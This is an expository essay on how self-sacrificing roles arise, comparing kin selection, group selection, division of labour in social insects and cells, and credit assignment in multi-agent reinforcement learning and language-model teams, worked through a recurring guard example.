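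The two processes can run at different speeds. The covariance equals p(1 − p) times the difference in average reward between guarding and not guarding. Converting a change in θ into a change in probability multiplies it by p(1 − p) again, while the replicator equation has this factor only once. If an agent guards 1% of the time, the extra factor is about 0.01, so guarding spreads about 100 times more slowly than in the replicator equation with the same step size.

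Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, places both processes in a single formula:

Δθ = Mf + b + ξ.

Here f is the force, usually the slope of performance with respect to each parameter, and M rescales that slope. The bias b covers effects such as momentum, and ξ is noise. M is the covariance matrix of traits in the population under natural selection and a constant in plain gradient descent, which explains the difference in speed above.

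Frank also derives a two-level version, in which an inner loop learns and an outer loop selects which results to keep. Some training methods work this way, copying a strong agent's weights over a weak agent's. Wang and colleagues evolved the networks that compute the agents' rewards while the agents were learning. However, Frank describes the formula as "a notational partition of change into specific parts". It shows that selection and learning can be written in the same form, but it does not predict what either will produce.

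Mertikopoulos and Sandholm (2016) prove in *Learning in games via reinforcement and regularization* that a broad class of learning rules shares several properties with the replicator dynamics. One is that agents abandon any action that is worse than some alternative no matter what the other agents do, as guarding is under an individual reward.

Another is that an arrangement is stable if every agent would lose reward by changing its action alone. Under a full group reward, all four arrangements with exactly one guard are stable in this sense. Once agents with separate policies have learned one of them, small disturbances do not undo it.

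The analogy with evolution does not hold for individuals that do worse than their groupmates. An animal with fewer offspring leaves fewer copies of its genes, and its groupmates' descendants take its place. A guard that loses payoff stays on the team, and if the agents have separate networks, its teammates' success does not change its weights. It stops guarding only if its own reward is higher when it does not guard. Selection within groups is unavoidable in nature, but among learning agents it depends on the reward, the baseline and whether the agents copy one another.

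### One theory or two?

The group-selection view may only restate the kinship view. Suppose that helpers have C fewer offspring than the other members of their group, and that each member gains B times the share of helpers in the group. The between-group part of the Price equation is then (B − C) times the variance between groups, and the within-group part is −C times the average variance within them. Their sum is positive when

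B × (variance between groups / total variance) > C.

This is Hamilton's rule. The fraction measures relatedness, or how closely an individual resembles its whole group, itself included. It is 1 if every group consists of clones. If members are assigned at random to groups of size N, it is about 1/N, because each individual is part of its own group. High relatedness and large differences between groups are therefore two descriptions of the same thing. Wilson and Wilson report that Hamilton drew this conclusion in the 1970s after reading Price, and came to see kin selection as a form of group selection.

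Nowak had called group selection a separate mechanism from kin selection, and Traulsen and Nowak challenged kin-selection theorists to derive their inequality. Lehmann and colleagues did so by splitting the helper gene's chance of taking over the population into its chance of taking over one group and its chance of spreading from there. Within the group, only the effect on the helper's own fitness matters, so helping is a disadvantage. When the gene spreads between groups, the group's benefit counts in full, because everyone in a group descends from a single recent ancestor and relatedness is therefore 1. The result is exactly Traulsen and Nowak's inequality. Lehmann and colleagues conclude that kin selection and group selection are the same process and that treating them as two only causes confusion.

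Their analysis also supports the group-selection view's main point. Helping spreads easily in these models because groups compete with groups. When relatives compete with their neighbours instead, that competition can cancel some of the benefit of helping, or all of it if generations do not overlap. Whether helping spreads therefore depends on who competes with whom as well as on relatedness. *The cancellation effect at the group level* adds that existing group-selection models also simplify by making every group compete equally with every other.

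Those who see a real difference mostly accept the algebra. Wilson and Wilson agree that both theories correctly predict what evolves. They object that an overall average hides how a trait evolved, including whether it spread despite being a disadvantage within every group. They think the important question is whether groups can have adaptations of their own, which Williams denied.

The Price equation does not always identify group selection correctly. Okasha discusses an example from the philosopher Elliott Sober in which tall organisms have more offspring whatever group they are in. Groups with more tall members therefore do better, so the equation's between-group part is positive even though the groups have no effect on anyone's reproduction.

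Okasha therefore prefers contextual analysis, which tests whether an individual's group helps to predict its fitness once its own trait is known. In Sober's example, the group does not help. For teams A and B, contextual analysis gives a group part of +0.125 and an individual part of −0.547. The total is still −0.422, but the group part is more than twice as large as in Price's split.

Contextual analysis has its own difficulty, which is that it can find a group effect even when neither team outdoes the other. If agents are compared with their own team's average, as in the first row of the baseline table, both teams average 0. The method still gives a group part of +0.078, because a non-guard's result depends on whether it has a guard for a teammate. The total change is therefore a property of the population, but the amount attributed to group selection depends partly on the method.

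Biologists' views are less polarised than the dispute suggests. *Beyond formal equivalence* (Martins and Nomura, 2026) reviewed 94 studies of group and multilevel selection, 68 of which discussed whether the approaches are equivalent. Twelve affirmed equivalence without qualification, three rejected it, and 53 took a qualified position, such as accepting that the mathematics is equivalent but not the explanations. One researcher classified all the studies, and the search covered only papers about models, so the proportions are approximate.

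The two notations are exactly equivalent for the rewards in the guard example, because each reward amounts to putting a weight w on the teammates' payoffs. A designer can use whichever is easier.

The group-level description is more natural when whole teams are copied. Martins and Nomura distinguish selection on individuals who live in groups from selection in which groups multiply or die out. An engineer who picks the best of many teams and duplicates it, with each member's policy intact, is using the second kind of selection. Team A would beat team B by 3 points to 0, and every copy of it would include a guard. The guard's low payoff relative to its teammates would not matter, because only the teams' scores are compared.

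## The division-of-labour view

The division-of-labour view holds that a shared interest permits self-sacrificing roles, but the task determines which ones exist. Copying a whole team preserves its guard, but does not explain why the team needed a guard, or why it needed one and not three. The best argument for this view is that roles can appear or vanish when the task changes and the reward stays the same. Suppose that the agents in the guard example share rewards as before, but each is protected only if two others are on guard. No number of guards then raises the team total above 0, so a group reward no longer favours guarding.

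### Castes as an allocation of labour

*Caste and Ecology in the Social Insects* (Oster and Wilson, 1979) gave the first full theory of how castes evolve. Its mathematical models treat castes as a colony's way of dividing its labour efficiently among many simultaneous needs. Those needs depend on the food and enemies around the nest.

Such a colony has a best caste ratio. *A colony-level optimization model provides a potential mechanism* (Nag and Bhat, 2022), which models ant colonies, places it at the point where one more worker would add the same benefit whichever task it did. Suppose that in a colony of 100 workers, f foragers bring in 20√f units of food and s soldiers save 10√s units from raiders. One more forager adds about 10/√f and one more soldier about 5/√s, which are equal at 80 foragers and 20 soldiers. If raids become worse and any given number of soldiers saves twice as much,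 the best split is 50 of each. In this calculation, a soldier's death matters only as lost labour.

*A Test of Optimal Caste Ratio Theory Using the Ant Camponotus* (Walker and Stamps, 1986) tested some of Oster and Wilson's predictions on an ant with two castes, soldiers that guard the nests and smaller workers that forage. The theory predicted a concave relationship between the numbers of soldiers and workers in the breeding season and a convex one in the rest of the year. Field counts supported both predictions, although a match in the shape of a curve is weaker evidence than a match in the ratio itself.

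The theory treats a colony as a single decision-maker. Twyman and Gardner (2026), in *A formal theory of group-level adaptation for obligate eusociality*, justify this for colonies with one queen and workers that never reproduce. Because only the queen reproduces, there is no selection within the colony, and the Price equation reduces to the covariance between a colony's success and its queen's genes. Selection then favours the colony traits that produce the most offspring, whether the queen's genes, the workers' genes or both control what the colony does. If the workers' genes have some control, selection is guaranteed to act on them only when workers and queen are related, but any relatedness above zero is enough.

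That result fits the claim that shared interest allows roles to develop but doesn't by itself produce them. But the model assumes workers are already sterile, so it supports Oster and Wilson's account of soldiers and foragers without explaining how workers became sterile.

### When specialists produce more than generalists

The best ratio of roles determines how many members do each job, but not which ones. A colony could keep 20 soldiers on duty by rotating all 100 workers through the job. Lasting roles benefit a group only if it produces more when the same members stay in the same job.

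Suppose two agents each have one unit of effort to divide between two tasks, and an agent that puts effort x into a task contributes x^k. Two specialists, one on each task, produce 1 per task. Two generalists each put half their effort into each task, so together they produce 2 × (½)^k per task.

| Returns | Specialists, per task | Generalists, per task |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating (k = 2) | 1 | 0.5 |
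| Constant (k = 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Diminishing (k = 0.5) | 1 | 1.41 |

Specialists do better exactly when k is above 1, that is, when doubling the effort more than doubles the result. All three rows use a group reward, but it favours roles only in the first. Researchers have proved a similar condition for teams of reinforcement learners.

*The evolution of division of labour in structured and unstructured groups* (Cooper, Frost and colleagues, 2021) gives two reasons why returns might accelerate. First, a task may take a lot of initial effort before it yields any benefit. In the algae related to *Volvox*, for example, a cell must grow to the size of a whole daughter colony before it can reproduce. Second, tasks may interfere with each other. In cyanobacteria, photosynthesis releases oxygen, which destroys the enzymes that capture nitrogen, so a cell that does both does them badly.

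Practice is a more familiar reason for dividing labour, and Adam Smith emphasised it in *The Wealth of Nations*, but it does not seem to apply to every insect. Dornhaus (2008), in *Specialization Does Not Predict Individual Efficiency in an Ant*, measured how much work individual ants completed per unit of time in four tasks, including foraging and carrying the brood to a new nest. Specialists were no more efficient than other workers. Division of labour in this species must therefore have some other benefit, such as less time lost moving between jobs, or no benefit of this kind.

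A penalty for switching guards can alone turn guarding into a role. If a team earns 3 points a round but loses 1 each time the guard changes, taking turns every round leaves it with 2 points a round, so a group reward favours a permanent guard.

### Germ cells and body cells

Neither specialist in the two-task example is worse off than the other. In most many-celled organisms, however, body cells keep the organism alive but leave no descendants, and only germ cells reproduce. Richard Michod, in a 2006 model, and Guy Cooper and Stuart West, in a later one, found that this division requires accelerating returns. Cooper and colleagues have since shown that accelerating returns are only one of three routes to it.

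In their model, a cell that puts effort z into helping has a fecundity of, for example, 1 − z. It also makes an amount z^α of something that keeps cells alive, where α corresponds to k. The cell gives a fraction λ of this to others and keeps the rest. Its expected number of offspring is its fecundity times its chance of survival, which depends on how much it keeps and receives. The group's fitness is the sum of its cells' expected numbers of offspring.

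The table applies these formulas to two cells that give away everything they make (λ = 1). With constant returns, for instance, generalists do best by putting half their effort into helping. Each then scores ½ × ½ = 0.25, for a total of 0.5. If one cell only helps and the other only reproduces, the helper scores 0 and the reproducer scores 1 × 1 = 1, for a total of 1.

| Returns from helping | Best generalists | One helper, one reproducer | Roles chosen at random |
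|---|---|---|---|
| Diminishing (α = 0.5) | 0.77 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Constant (α = 1) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Accelerating (α = 2) | 0.30 | 1 | 0.5 |

Unlike the specialists in the two-task example, the helper and reproducer do best even when returns diminish, because help and fecundity multiply. Help is therefore worth most to a cell that puts everything into reproduction. Cooper and colleagues call this route reciprocal specialisation. It works only if the helper gives enough away. In the two-cell case, λ must be above 0.5 with constant returns and above 0.77 when α is 0.5.

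Self-sacrifice easily meets this requirement, since a helper that dies cannot keep any of the benefit. Cooper and colleagues cite the gut bacterium *Salmonella enterica*, in which some cells sacrifice themselves during an infection and so help the rest.

The remaining route starts from differences between the cells. Yanni, Jacobeen and colleagues had found in *Topological constraints in early multicellularity favor reproductive division of labor* (2020) that helpers can evolve despite diminishing returns when cells share only with their immediate neighbours. Cooper and colleagues traced part of this result to the cells' positions in the group. In a branching group, cells with two neighbours receive less help than cells with three, so they give up less by reproducing less, and selection makes them the helpers. Claus Rueffler, Joachim Hermisson and Günter Wagner had identified the same three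 routes in a more general model in 2012.

The last column of the table shows the problem with cells taking roles at random. Half of the pairs consist of two helpers or two reproducers and leave no offspring, so random roles beat generalists only when returns accelerate. Cooper and colleagues proved that this holds for any group structure. The other routes need a way to settle which cell does what, and it must exist before the roles evolve or appear along with them. Accelerating returns are therefore the most likely starting point for roles in a group whose members cannot yet coordinate.

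A form of self-sacrifice evolved within weeks in yeast when researchers repeatedly selected the cells that sank fastest in a test tube. Within 60 days, clusters of attached cells had replaced single cells in all ten populations, and the clusters soon evolved a higher rate of programmed cell death. This was surprising, because a death can break a cluster in two, and smaller clusters sink more slowly. Libby, Ratcliff and colleagues (2014), in *Geometry Shapes Evolution of Early Multicellularity*, explain the higher death rate by the shape of the clusters. Each new cell stays attached to its parent, and in their model the interior runs out of room by the twelfth round of division. Clusters that break up escape this limit and end up with more cells in total. The cells in a cluster were closely related from the start, since they descend from one another, but if the model is right, it was the lack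 of space that made the deaths worthwhile.

### Response thresholds

Some mechanism must still sort individuals into roles, and an insect colony has no manager to do it. *An Evolutionary Perspective on Self-Organized Division of Labor in Social Insects* (Duarte, Weissing and colleagues, 2011) reviews several models of how roles can arise from simple rules. In one of the best known, each task gives off a signal that grows while the task is neglected, and each individual starts work when the signal reaches that individual's threshold.

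*Evolution of self-organized division of labor in a response threshold model* (Duarte, Pen and colleagues, 2012) compares this to sharing housework. Suppose one housemate washes up when there are five dirty dishes and another when there are ten. The pile never reaches ten, so the second housemate never washes anything. A modest difference in tolerance has given the first housemate a permanent role. If the first moves out, the pile grows to ten and the second takes over. Studies of bumblebees and ants fit the model, since different workers consistently start heating or cooling the nest at different temperatures.

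In a variant of the threshold model, an individual's threshold for a task falls when it does the task and rises when it doesn't. Even identical individuals can then drift into different roles, because whoever happens to do a task first becomes readier to do it again. Some evidence comes from the ant *Cerapachys biroi*, in which workers whose early foraging trips had succeeded later foraged more often than others of the same age.

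The model also separates how many individuals work on a task from who they are. If S is the strength of the signal and A the number of individuals at work, then in each time step

S changes by δ − αA,

where δ is the growth of the signal and α (here no longer the shape of the returns) is the amount by which each worker reduces it. The signal is steady when A = δ/α. With the values that Duarte, Pen and colleagues used, 1 and 0.03, that is 33 workers out of 100 for each task. The thresholds do not appear in the formula. They determine only which individuals do the work.

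To find out when different thresholds would evolve, Duarte, Pen and colleagues simulated 1,000 colonies of 100 workers. All the workers began with the same thresholds, and the colonies that worked best produced the most offspring. When workers lost no time by changing tasks, the thresholds fell to zero, so every worker was ready to do anything and specialisation disappeared. When changing tasks took two or more time steps, the thresholds split into distinct groups. By the end, 56% of these colonies scored above 0.5 on a scale where 0 means that workers choose tasks at random and 1 means that each sticks to one task. Family structure and competition between colonies were the same in both cases, and only the time lost by switching differed, so the result strongly supports the division-of-labour view, though only in a simulation.

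The same simulations suggest that colonies do not always reach their best caste ratio. When the ideal was three workers on one task for every one on the other, most colonies stayed close to equal numbers because the formula for A gave the same number for both tasks. Duarte, Scholtens and Weissing (2012), in *Implications of Behavioral Architecture for the Evolution of Self-Organized Division of Labor*, replaced the thresholds with small neural networks. Without switching costs, simple networks evolved a three-to-one split when equal numbers would have been best. Adding a connection that carried over each worker's own recent activity allowed specialisation to evolve under more conditions. The roles that emerge therefore depend on what individuals can sense and remember as well as on the task.

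Roles can also emerge without any shared interest. When researchers forced normally solitary ant queens or bees to live in pairs, the two often specialised in different tasks. Duarte, Weissing and colleagues doubt that this specialisation would last many generations in nature, because selection would remove the tendency to take on a costly task.

### Who gets the deadly work

According to the division-of-labour view, when group members differ, the dangerous work should go to those with the least to lose. An animal that can breed stands to lose its future offspring, while a sterile worker stands to lose the work it would still have done for the colony. If members are identical, neither relatedness nor a group reward determines who takes the worst role.

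Suppose one agent in the guard example is nearly out of battery, so that it loses 1 point by guarding instead of 3. The team total is then 5 if this agent guards and 3 if any other does, so the group reward is now highest when this agent guards. Under a mixed reward, the weight w on the teammates' payoffs only has to exceed 1/6 for this agent to guard, compared with 1/2 for the others.

Age has a similar effect. Suppose a worker can live for 40 days, with 20 days assigned to nursing in the safety of the nest and 20 to foraging, and has a 10% chance of dying each day it forages. If it nurses first, the colony gets 20 days of nursing and on average 8.8 of foraging. If it forages first, the colony still gets an average of 8.8 days of foraging but only 2.4 of nursing, because only 12% of workers survive to nurse. Ants and honeybees typically work in the nest when young and forage when old. *Task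 allocation in a cooperative society* reports that in computer simulations, leaving the deadlier task to older workers did better than other ways of dividing tasks by age.

*Explosive Backpacks in Old Termite Workers* (Šobotník, Bourguignon and colleagues, 2012) reports that workers of the termite *Neocapritermes taracua* carry pouches of copper-containing crystals on their backs. In a fight, a worker's body can rupture, and the crystals mix with a secretion from its salivary glands to form a toxic droplet. As workers age, their jaws wear down and they become less able to do ordinary work, while their crystals grow and they become more ready to burst. National Geographic's *Aging termites put on suicide backpacks full of chemical weapons* repeats a remark by Edward O. Wilson, which the researchers had quoted, that ants send their old females to war whereas humans send their young men.

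Old termites give up less by dying, but they also carry more poison. In Hamilton's rule, the cost c is lower and the benefit b is higher, so we cannot tell from this observation which matters more.

The distinction matters for an old theory that the first insect helpers were daughters with poor prospects of breeding. Field (2025), in *Role specialization and reproductive division of labour at the origin of eusociality*, gives the example of a daughter who could raise 2.5 offspring alone or help her mother raise 15 instead of 10. She is related by one-half to both her siblings and her own young, so the five extra siblings are worth 2.5 to her and her own offspring 1.25. But a weak daughter may also be a poor forager. If her help added only two siblings, it would be worth 1, and she would do better to leave. Nobody has tested whether females with low fertility are good enough at other work.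 Field thinks the theory is more plausible where helpers mainly guard the nest against small enemies, since even a weak guard may repel them.

A group can also neglect the members who do its work when losing them does it little harm. *Asymmetry, division of labour and the evolution of ageing in multicellular organisms* models an organism made of two cells that divide their resources between foraging, reproduction and repairing damage. In the most extreme case, which arose when the organism could regrow a dead cell, one cell came to do all the reproducing, while the other put everything into foraging and did no repairs. Because the organism could replace the forager with little loss, the forager evolved to wear out.

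### Obstacles for the first specialists

Close relatedness should make helping easy to evolve, yet Field notes that only a small proportion of nest-building wasp and bee species are social. This suggests that something other than relatedness is often missing. Disease and enemies attracted to larger nests may be part of the explanation, but Field concentrates on the difficulty that animals face in specialising when they evolved to do everything themselves.

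One obstacle is that effort may not transfer well between tasks. If a mother lays all the eggs and her daughter collects all the food, each must do twice as much of her task as a lone female does just to match two females nesting alone. But a solitary female usually has only one or two mature eggs at a time, and daylight and wing wear limit how much a forager can collect.

A group may also have the wrong ratio of specialists. In one solitary digger wasp, Field and colleagues estimated that producing an egg takes about half the resources needed to feed the offspring, so a female spends a third of her resources on eggs and two-thirds on food. Suppose that each female alone raises four young. If she could put all her effort into one task, she could lay 12 eggs or feed six young. A pair of specialists would therefore raise six young, compared with eight for two solitary females. Two foragers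 and one egg-layer would raise 12, the same as three females nesting separately. Because this example assumes constant returns on effort, even specialists in the right ratio need a further advantage to outperform solitary females, such as time saved by not switching tasks.

A lack of coordination can waste the gains from specialisation. When two females of the wasp *Ammophila* fed the same offspring, each brought as much food as a lone mother would, so the offspring were heavier but there were no more of them. The ants and bees that divided tasks when researchers paired them coordinated better, but Field cautions that they may have inherited this ability from social ancestors or use it at other stages of life. He calls much of his argument speculative, since few researchers have measured these trade-offs in solitary insects.

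The obstacles shrink as colonies grow. In a large colony, a worker has little chance of replacing the queen, so she loses little by developing without working ovaries. More specialised workers make the colony more efficient, which lets it grow further and reduces each worker's chance of becoming queen even more.

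## The credit-assignment view

On the credit-assignment view, explaining why a learning agent takes on a self-sacrificing role does not require biology. If every agent receives the group reward, they all have the same objective, and guarding is one part of the joint plan that earns the most reward. A single program controlling all four agents would post one as a guard for the same reason that a chess player gives up a pawn. But whether agents that learn separately can find that plan depends on credit assignment, which means working out how much each agent contributed to a joint result.

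### One reward for many learners

*LangMARL* (Yao, Da and colleagues, 2026) defines the cooperative problem in the standard way, as a search for the policies that earn the highest expected group reward when each agent sees only part of the environment. The definition does not include individual payoffs, so the agents' goals do not conflict.

Group rewards make credit assignment difficult because many agents learn from a single number. Suppose that 25 teams like the one in the guard example all receive the sum of the 25 team totals. An agent that guards an unguarded team raises this sum by 3. But if every agent guards 10% of the time, the sum of the other 24 teams' totals has a standard deviation of 6.7. When an agent is its team's only guard, the overall sum will therefore still be below average nearly four times in ten, and the algorithm will make guarding less likely. These errors cancel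 out over many attempts because the other teams' results are independent of the agent's choice, but the number of attempts needed grows in proportion to the number of teams.

Even without noise, agents that learn separately can miss the best plan. Suppose a task needs two guards at once, and the team total is 0 with no guard, −3 with one and +4 with two. Guarding then raises the expected total only if the other agent guards more than 30% of the time. Two agents that start below that level will both learn to stop guarding.

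### Lazy agents

A group reward can also lead an agent to do nothing. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017) call this the lazy agent problem in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*. Their example is a two-player soccer team whose reward is the number of goals it scores. Once one player is the better scorer, the other's shots lower the team's average result, so the weaker player learns to avoid shooting and never improves.

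Laziness in this sense differs from free riding. A free rider gains by leaving the work to others, but a lazy agent loses reward along with its teammates if the team would have done better with two scorers. Not every idle agent is lazy. In the guard example, three of the four agents are right not to guard.

Language models can become lazy too. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) examines pairs in which one agent plans and the other works through the problem. After joint training, the second agent often returned blanks and left the work to the planner, and the pair gave wrong answers. An unequal division of work therefore does not by itself show that the group benefits from it.

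### Difference rewards

One remedy is to reward each agent for the difference it makes:

difference reward = group's result − group's result without the agent's act.

*Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* (Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer, 1999) called the difference reward the "wonderful life utility", after the film in which a man sees what the world would have been like without him. In the guard example, an agent that does not guard has a difference reward of 0, and the guards have the difference rewards below.

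| Agents on guard | Team total | Total with one guard fewer | Each guard's difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | +3 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| 3 | −1 | 2 | −3 |
| 4 | −4 | −1 | −3 |

An agent gains by guarding if no other agent is doing so and loses if one already is, so the agents learn to post exactly one guard. Although each agent gets a different number, that number measures the agent's effect on the group, so it is not an individual reward.

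The agent's own action cannot change the subtracted term, so if only that agent changes its action, its difference reward changes by exactly as much as the group reward. The incentive to guard is therefore the same, and only the noise is smaller. With 25 teams, the results of the other 24 appear in both terms and cancel.

Wolpert and his colleagues tested this on a problem about a crowded bar. Every week, each of 168 agents chose one of seven nights to attend. A night with y visitors was worth y × e^(−y/6), which is highest with six visitors, so there were four times as many agents as the bar could comfortably hold over the week. The best arrangement puts six agents on each of six nights and the other 132 on the remaining night, which is then worth almost nothing.

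With difference rewards, the agents found this arrangement, and the average value of a week was 13.05. Agents that received the group reward had reached only 6.01 after 2,000 weeks. They eventually found the best arrangement, but it took them 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long as with the difference reward. A third set of agents received an individual reward, an equal share of the value of the night they attended. They spread out evenly over the week, overcrowded every night and reached 3.25.

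If an agent's payoff is its share of its night's value, an agent on the crowded night makes a real sacrifice. It would gain 0.31 by moving to a night with six visitors, but those six would lose a total of 0.34. Under a mixed reward, it would stay only if the weight w on the others' payoffs were above 0.92.

This is good evidence for the credit-assignment view. Each agent learned from its own estimates, without shared weights, and there were no rival groups. However, Wolpert and colleagues report only how many agents attended each night, not which ones. The experiment therefore shows that some agents made sacrifices, but not whether the same agents made them every week.

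### Learned estimates of credit

Calculating a difference reward requires knowing what would have happened without the agent's action. *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (2017) points out that this can require a separate simulation for every agent. Its method, COMA, instead trains a critic, a network that predicts the group's result from everyone's actions. For each agent, COMA averages the critic's predictions over all the agent's possible actions, holding its teammates' actions fixed, and uses that average as the baseline. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes this as computing the difference reward from a learned critic.

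Suppose an agent guards 20% of the time and no teammate is guarding. Its baseline is 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.6, so guarding has an advantage of 3 − 0.6 = +2.4. If a teammate is already guarding, the baseline is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 3 = 2.8, and guarding has an advantage of 2 − 2.8 = −0.8.

Sunehag and colleagues took another approach, called value factorisation. They gave each agent a network that scores its possible actions, and trained the networks so that their scores added up to a prediction of the team's reward. Each agent then chose the action it scored highest. Across seven tasks, this worked much better than training agents separately on the team reward.

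In Checkers, one of the tasks, one player has to take on a self-sacrificing role. A sensitive player earns the team 10 points for each apple it eats and loses 10 for each lemon, while a less sensitive player earns or loses only 1. Lemons stand between the players and the apples. The best plan is for the less sensitive player to eat the lemons in the way, losing a point for each, and leave the apples to its teammate.

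A sum of separate scores can't show how the value of one agent's act can depend on what the others do. Suppose two agents each guard half the time and the other two never do. Guarding raises the team's total by 3 if the partner is not guarding and lowers it by 1 if the partner is, for an average of +1. The sum can reflect only that average, so both agents guard and the team gets 2 instead of the 3 it would get if only one did, at least until their new behaviour changes the average.

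### The dispute over language-model teams

Researchers disagree about whether teams of language models need credit assignment. In *LangMARL*, each agent's policy is a set of written instructions. A language model reads the record of a whole episode and comments on each agent's contribution, and other models use the comments to rewrite that agent's instructions. When Yao and colleagues replaced this individual feedback with one shared reward, performance dropped clearly in both of their test games, a cooking game and one in which up to 20 pistons move a ball. The result may not carry over to ordinary reinforcement learning, because they rewrote instructions instead of training weights.

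*Kimi K2.5* (2026), a technical report on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, avoids the problem by training only the orchestrator, the agent that hands out the work. The subagents' weights stay frozen, which the report justifies by citing unstable training and ambiguous credit. Whether the final answer is right or wrong does not show how well each subagent did. The orchestrator also received temporary bonuses for creating subagents and for subtasks they finished, because it could otherwise settle into doing everything itself.

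Zarov and colleagues, by contrast, trained every agent in *Avalon-M1* on one undivided group signal. Average scores on 16 benchmarks rose from 46.3% to 51.8%, and they conclude that per-agent credit is "not a prerequisite" for learning useful organisation. They also cite earlier work on the video game StarCraft, where agents trained on the team reward alone matched those trained with credit-assignment methods. But their method needed large batches of attempts, and they are unsure whether it would work for hundreds of agents. They offer it as a baseline for later comparisons, so their result doesn't establish that an undivided signal works as well as divided credit, only that it can work.

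Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Coordination*, compared the options directly by training copies of one model on the same data and testing them on BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. The model scored 72.5% before this training, 70.4% when they trained only the main agent, 71.0% when all agents shared the team's credit, and 73.5% when credit depended on each subagent's contribution. In the last version, a separate model judged each subagent's report, so that a subagent could not lose credit for a helpful report when the team failed or gain credit for a harmful one when the team succeeded.

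These differences are small, but the reports themselves changed in the same direction. The proportion of helpful reports fell from 27% to 21% with shared credit and rose to 32% with credit for contributions. Wu and colleagues compared only four attempts at each question, whereas *Avalon-M1* compared 16. The two results are compatible because the noise in a shared signal averages out over more attempts.

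*Recursive Collective Intelligence* (He, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested Shapley credit on a task in which agents look for contradictions in a shared set of documents. Shapley credit averages what an agent adds to the result over every order in which the members could have joined the group. The table gives the results for four agents. Precision is the percentage of reported contradictions that are real, recall is the percentage of real contradictions that the group found, and F1 combines the two. Training aimed to improve the group's F1.

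| Reward | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 33.3 | 6.2 | 10.5 |
| Own success | 12.2 | 5.5 | 7.7 |
| Team reward | 15.3 | 8.3 | 10.9 |
| Shapley credit | 58.4 | 9.2 | 15.9 |

The team reward halved precision, but it favours some loss of precision when F1 is low. He and colleagues prove that reporting a doubtful contradiction raises expected F1 whenever its probability of being real is more than half the current F1. With an F1 near 10%, a claim that is 6% likely to be real is therefore worth making. The team reward made little difference to F1 with four agents. With eight, it lowered F1 from 19.5 to 15.8, while Shapley credit raised it to 20.1.

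However, Shapley credit does not always favour the best joint plan. If two agents guard, each adds 3 when it joins first and −1 when it joins second, so each receives an average of 1. An agent that does not guard receives 0, so a second agent gains by guarding even though this lowers the team total from 3 to 2. Difference rewards do not create this incentive.

These studies suggest that dividing the credit helps a group learn more reliably and in fewer attempts, but that the group can learn without it if it can try enough times.

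### What the view predicts

According to the credit-assignment view, sacrifice should appear wherever it raises the group's total and the agents can discover it, and disappear when each agent's reward is its own payoff. *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (Wolpert and Tumer, 2011) gives a traffic example of the second case. Six drivers split evenly between two routes, and each has a travel cost of 83. A new road then connects the routes. The first driver to use it lowers its own cost by 2 but raises the combined cost of the other five by 28, so staying off the road is a sacrifice. If every driver minimises its own cost, each ends up with a cost of 92.

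The biological views share some of these predictions but differ on others:

- **Kinship:** Relatedness and shared weights should matter only if they change the reward or make learning easier. Agents with separate networks should make the same sacrifices under a group reward, provided they can find the plan.
- **Group selection:** A single group should be enough, as in the bar experiment. A defender of group selection could reply that the algorithm still compares the group's better attempts with its worse ones, which amounts to competition between groups.
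- **Division of labour:** Both views expect the task to determine which roles are useful. The credit-assignment view adds that a useful role may never appear, and that better credit can produce it without any change in the task. The bar experiment supports this, since the group reward and the difference reward favour the same arrangement but agents found it much sooner with the difference reward.

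The credit-assignment view takes the group reward as given. This is reasonable for a team of robots, whose designer chose the reward, but no one assigns a group reward to ants. Explaining why a worker's interests overlap with her colony's still requires relatedness or selection between colonies.

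## Is a shared reward enough, or must agents also share genes or weights?

Ants in a colony are closely related, compete with other colonies and share an interest in their colony's success, so it is hard to tell which of these factors sustains the workers' sacrifices. In simulations, researchers can vary each factor separately. Many of these experiments use an evolutionary algorithm, which starts with random networks, copies the higher-scoring ones more often and makes small random changes to the copies. The agents do not learn during their lives.

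### Clones, strangers and the level of selection

In *Genetic Team Composition and Level of Selection in the Evolution of Cooperation*, Waibel, Keller and Floreano (2009) tested every combination of two of these factors. They simulated teams of ten small robots that pushed tokens to one wall of an arena, each steered by its own neural network. Each team consisted of either ten clones or ten unrelated robots. A robot's chance of passing on its genes depended on its own points under individual selection and on the team's total under team selection. They ran each of the four combinations 20 times on each of three tasks, with 100 teams and 300 generations per run.

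One of the tasks called for sacrifice. The arena held six small tokens and four large ones. A single robot could push a small token, which earned that robot 1 point. Pushing a large token took two robots and earned each of the team's ten members 1 point. If two robots push a large token while a third pushes a small one, the third ends up with 2 points and the other two with 1 each. But the large token adds 10 points to the team's total, while the small one adds only 1.

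| Team | Selection | Tokens collected in the higher proportion |
|---|---|---|
| Clones | Individual | Large |
| Clones | Team | Large |
| Unrelated | Team | Large |
| Unrelated | Individual | Small |

Either shared genes or team selection was therefore enough to produce sacrifice. Unrelated robots made sacrifices under team selection, which is evidence against the idea that sacrifice requires kinship. A defender of Hamilton's rule can reply that team selection removes the reproductive disadvantage, because a robot's chance of leaving copies then depends on the team's total, and pushing a large token raises that total. The robot loses points without losing descendants, much as a guard trained on a group reward loses individual payoff without lowering the reward it learns from.

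The level of selection made no difference for clones because all ten teammates carry the same genes. Differences between them cannot favour one set of genes over another, so the within-group part of the Price equation is zero.

Teams of unrelated robots under team selection chose the right tokens but scored lower than teams of clones. Waibel and colleagues attribute this partly to poor credit assignment, because how many copies a robot leaves depends on its teammates' performance as well as its own. A team of clones avoids the problem because its score measures a single set of genes. Clones still did better when the researchers tested the same number of genomes in both kinds of team and gave the points for a large token only to the two robots that pushed it. This may be because a clone has to coordinate with only one type of partner, while a robot in a mixed team has nine different partners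 that change every generation.

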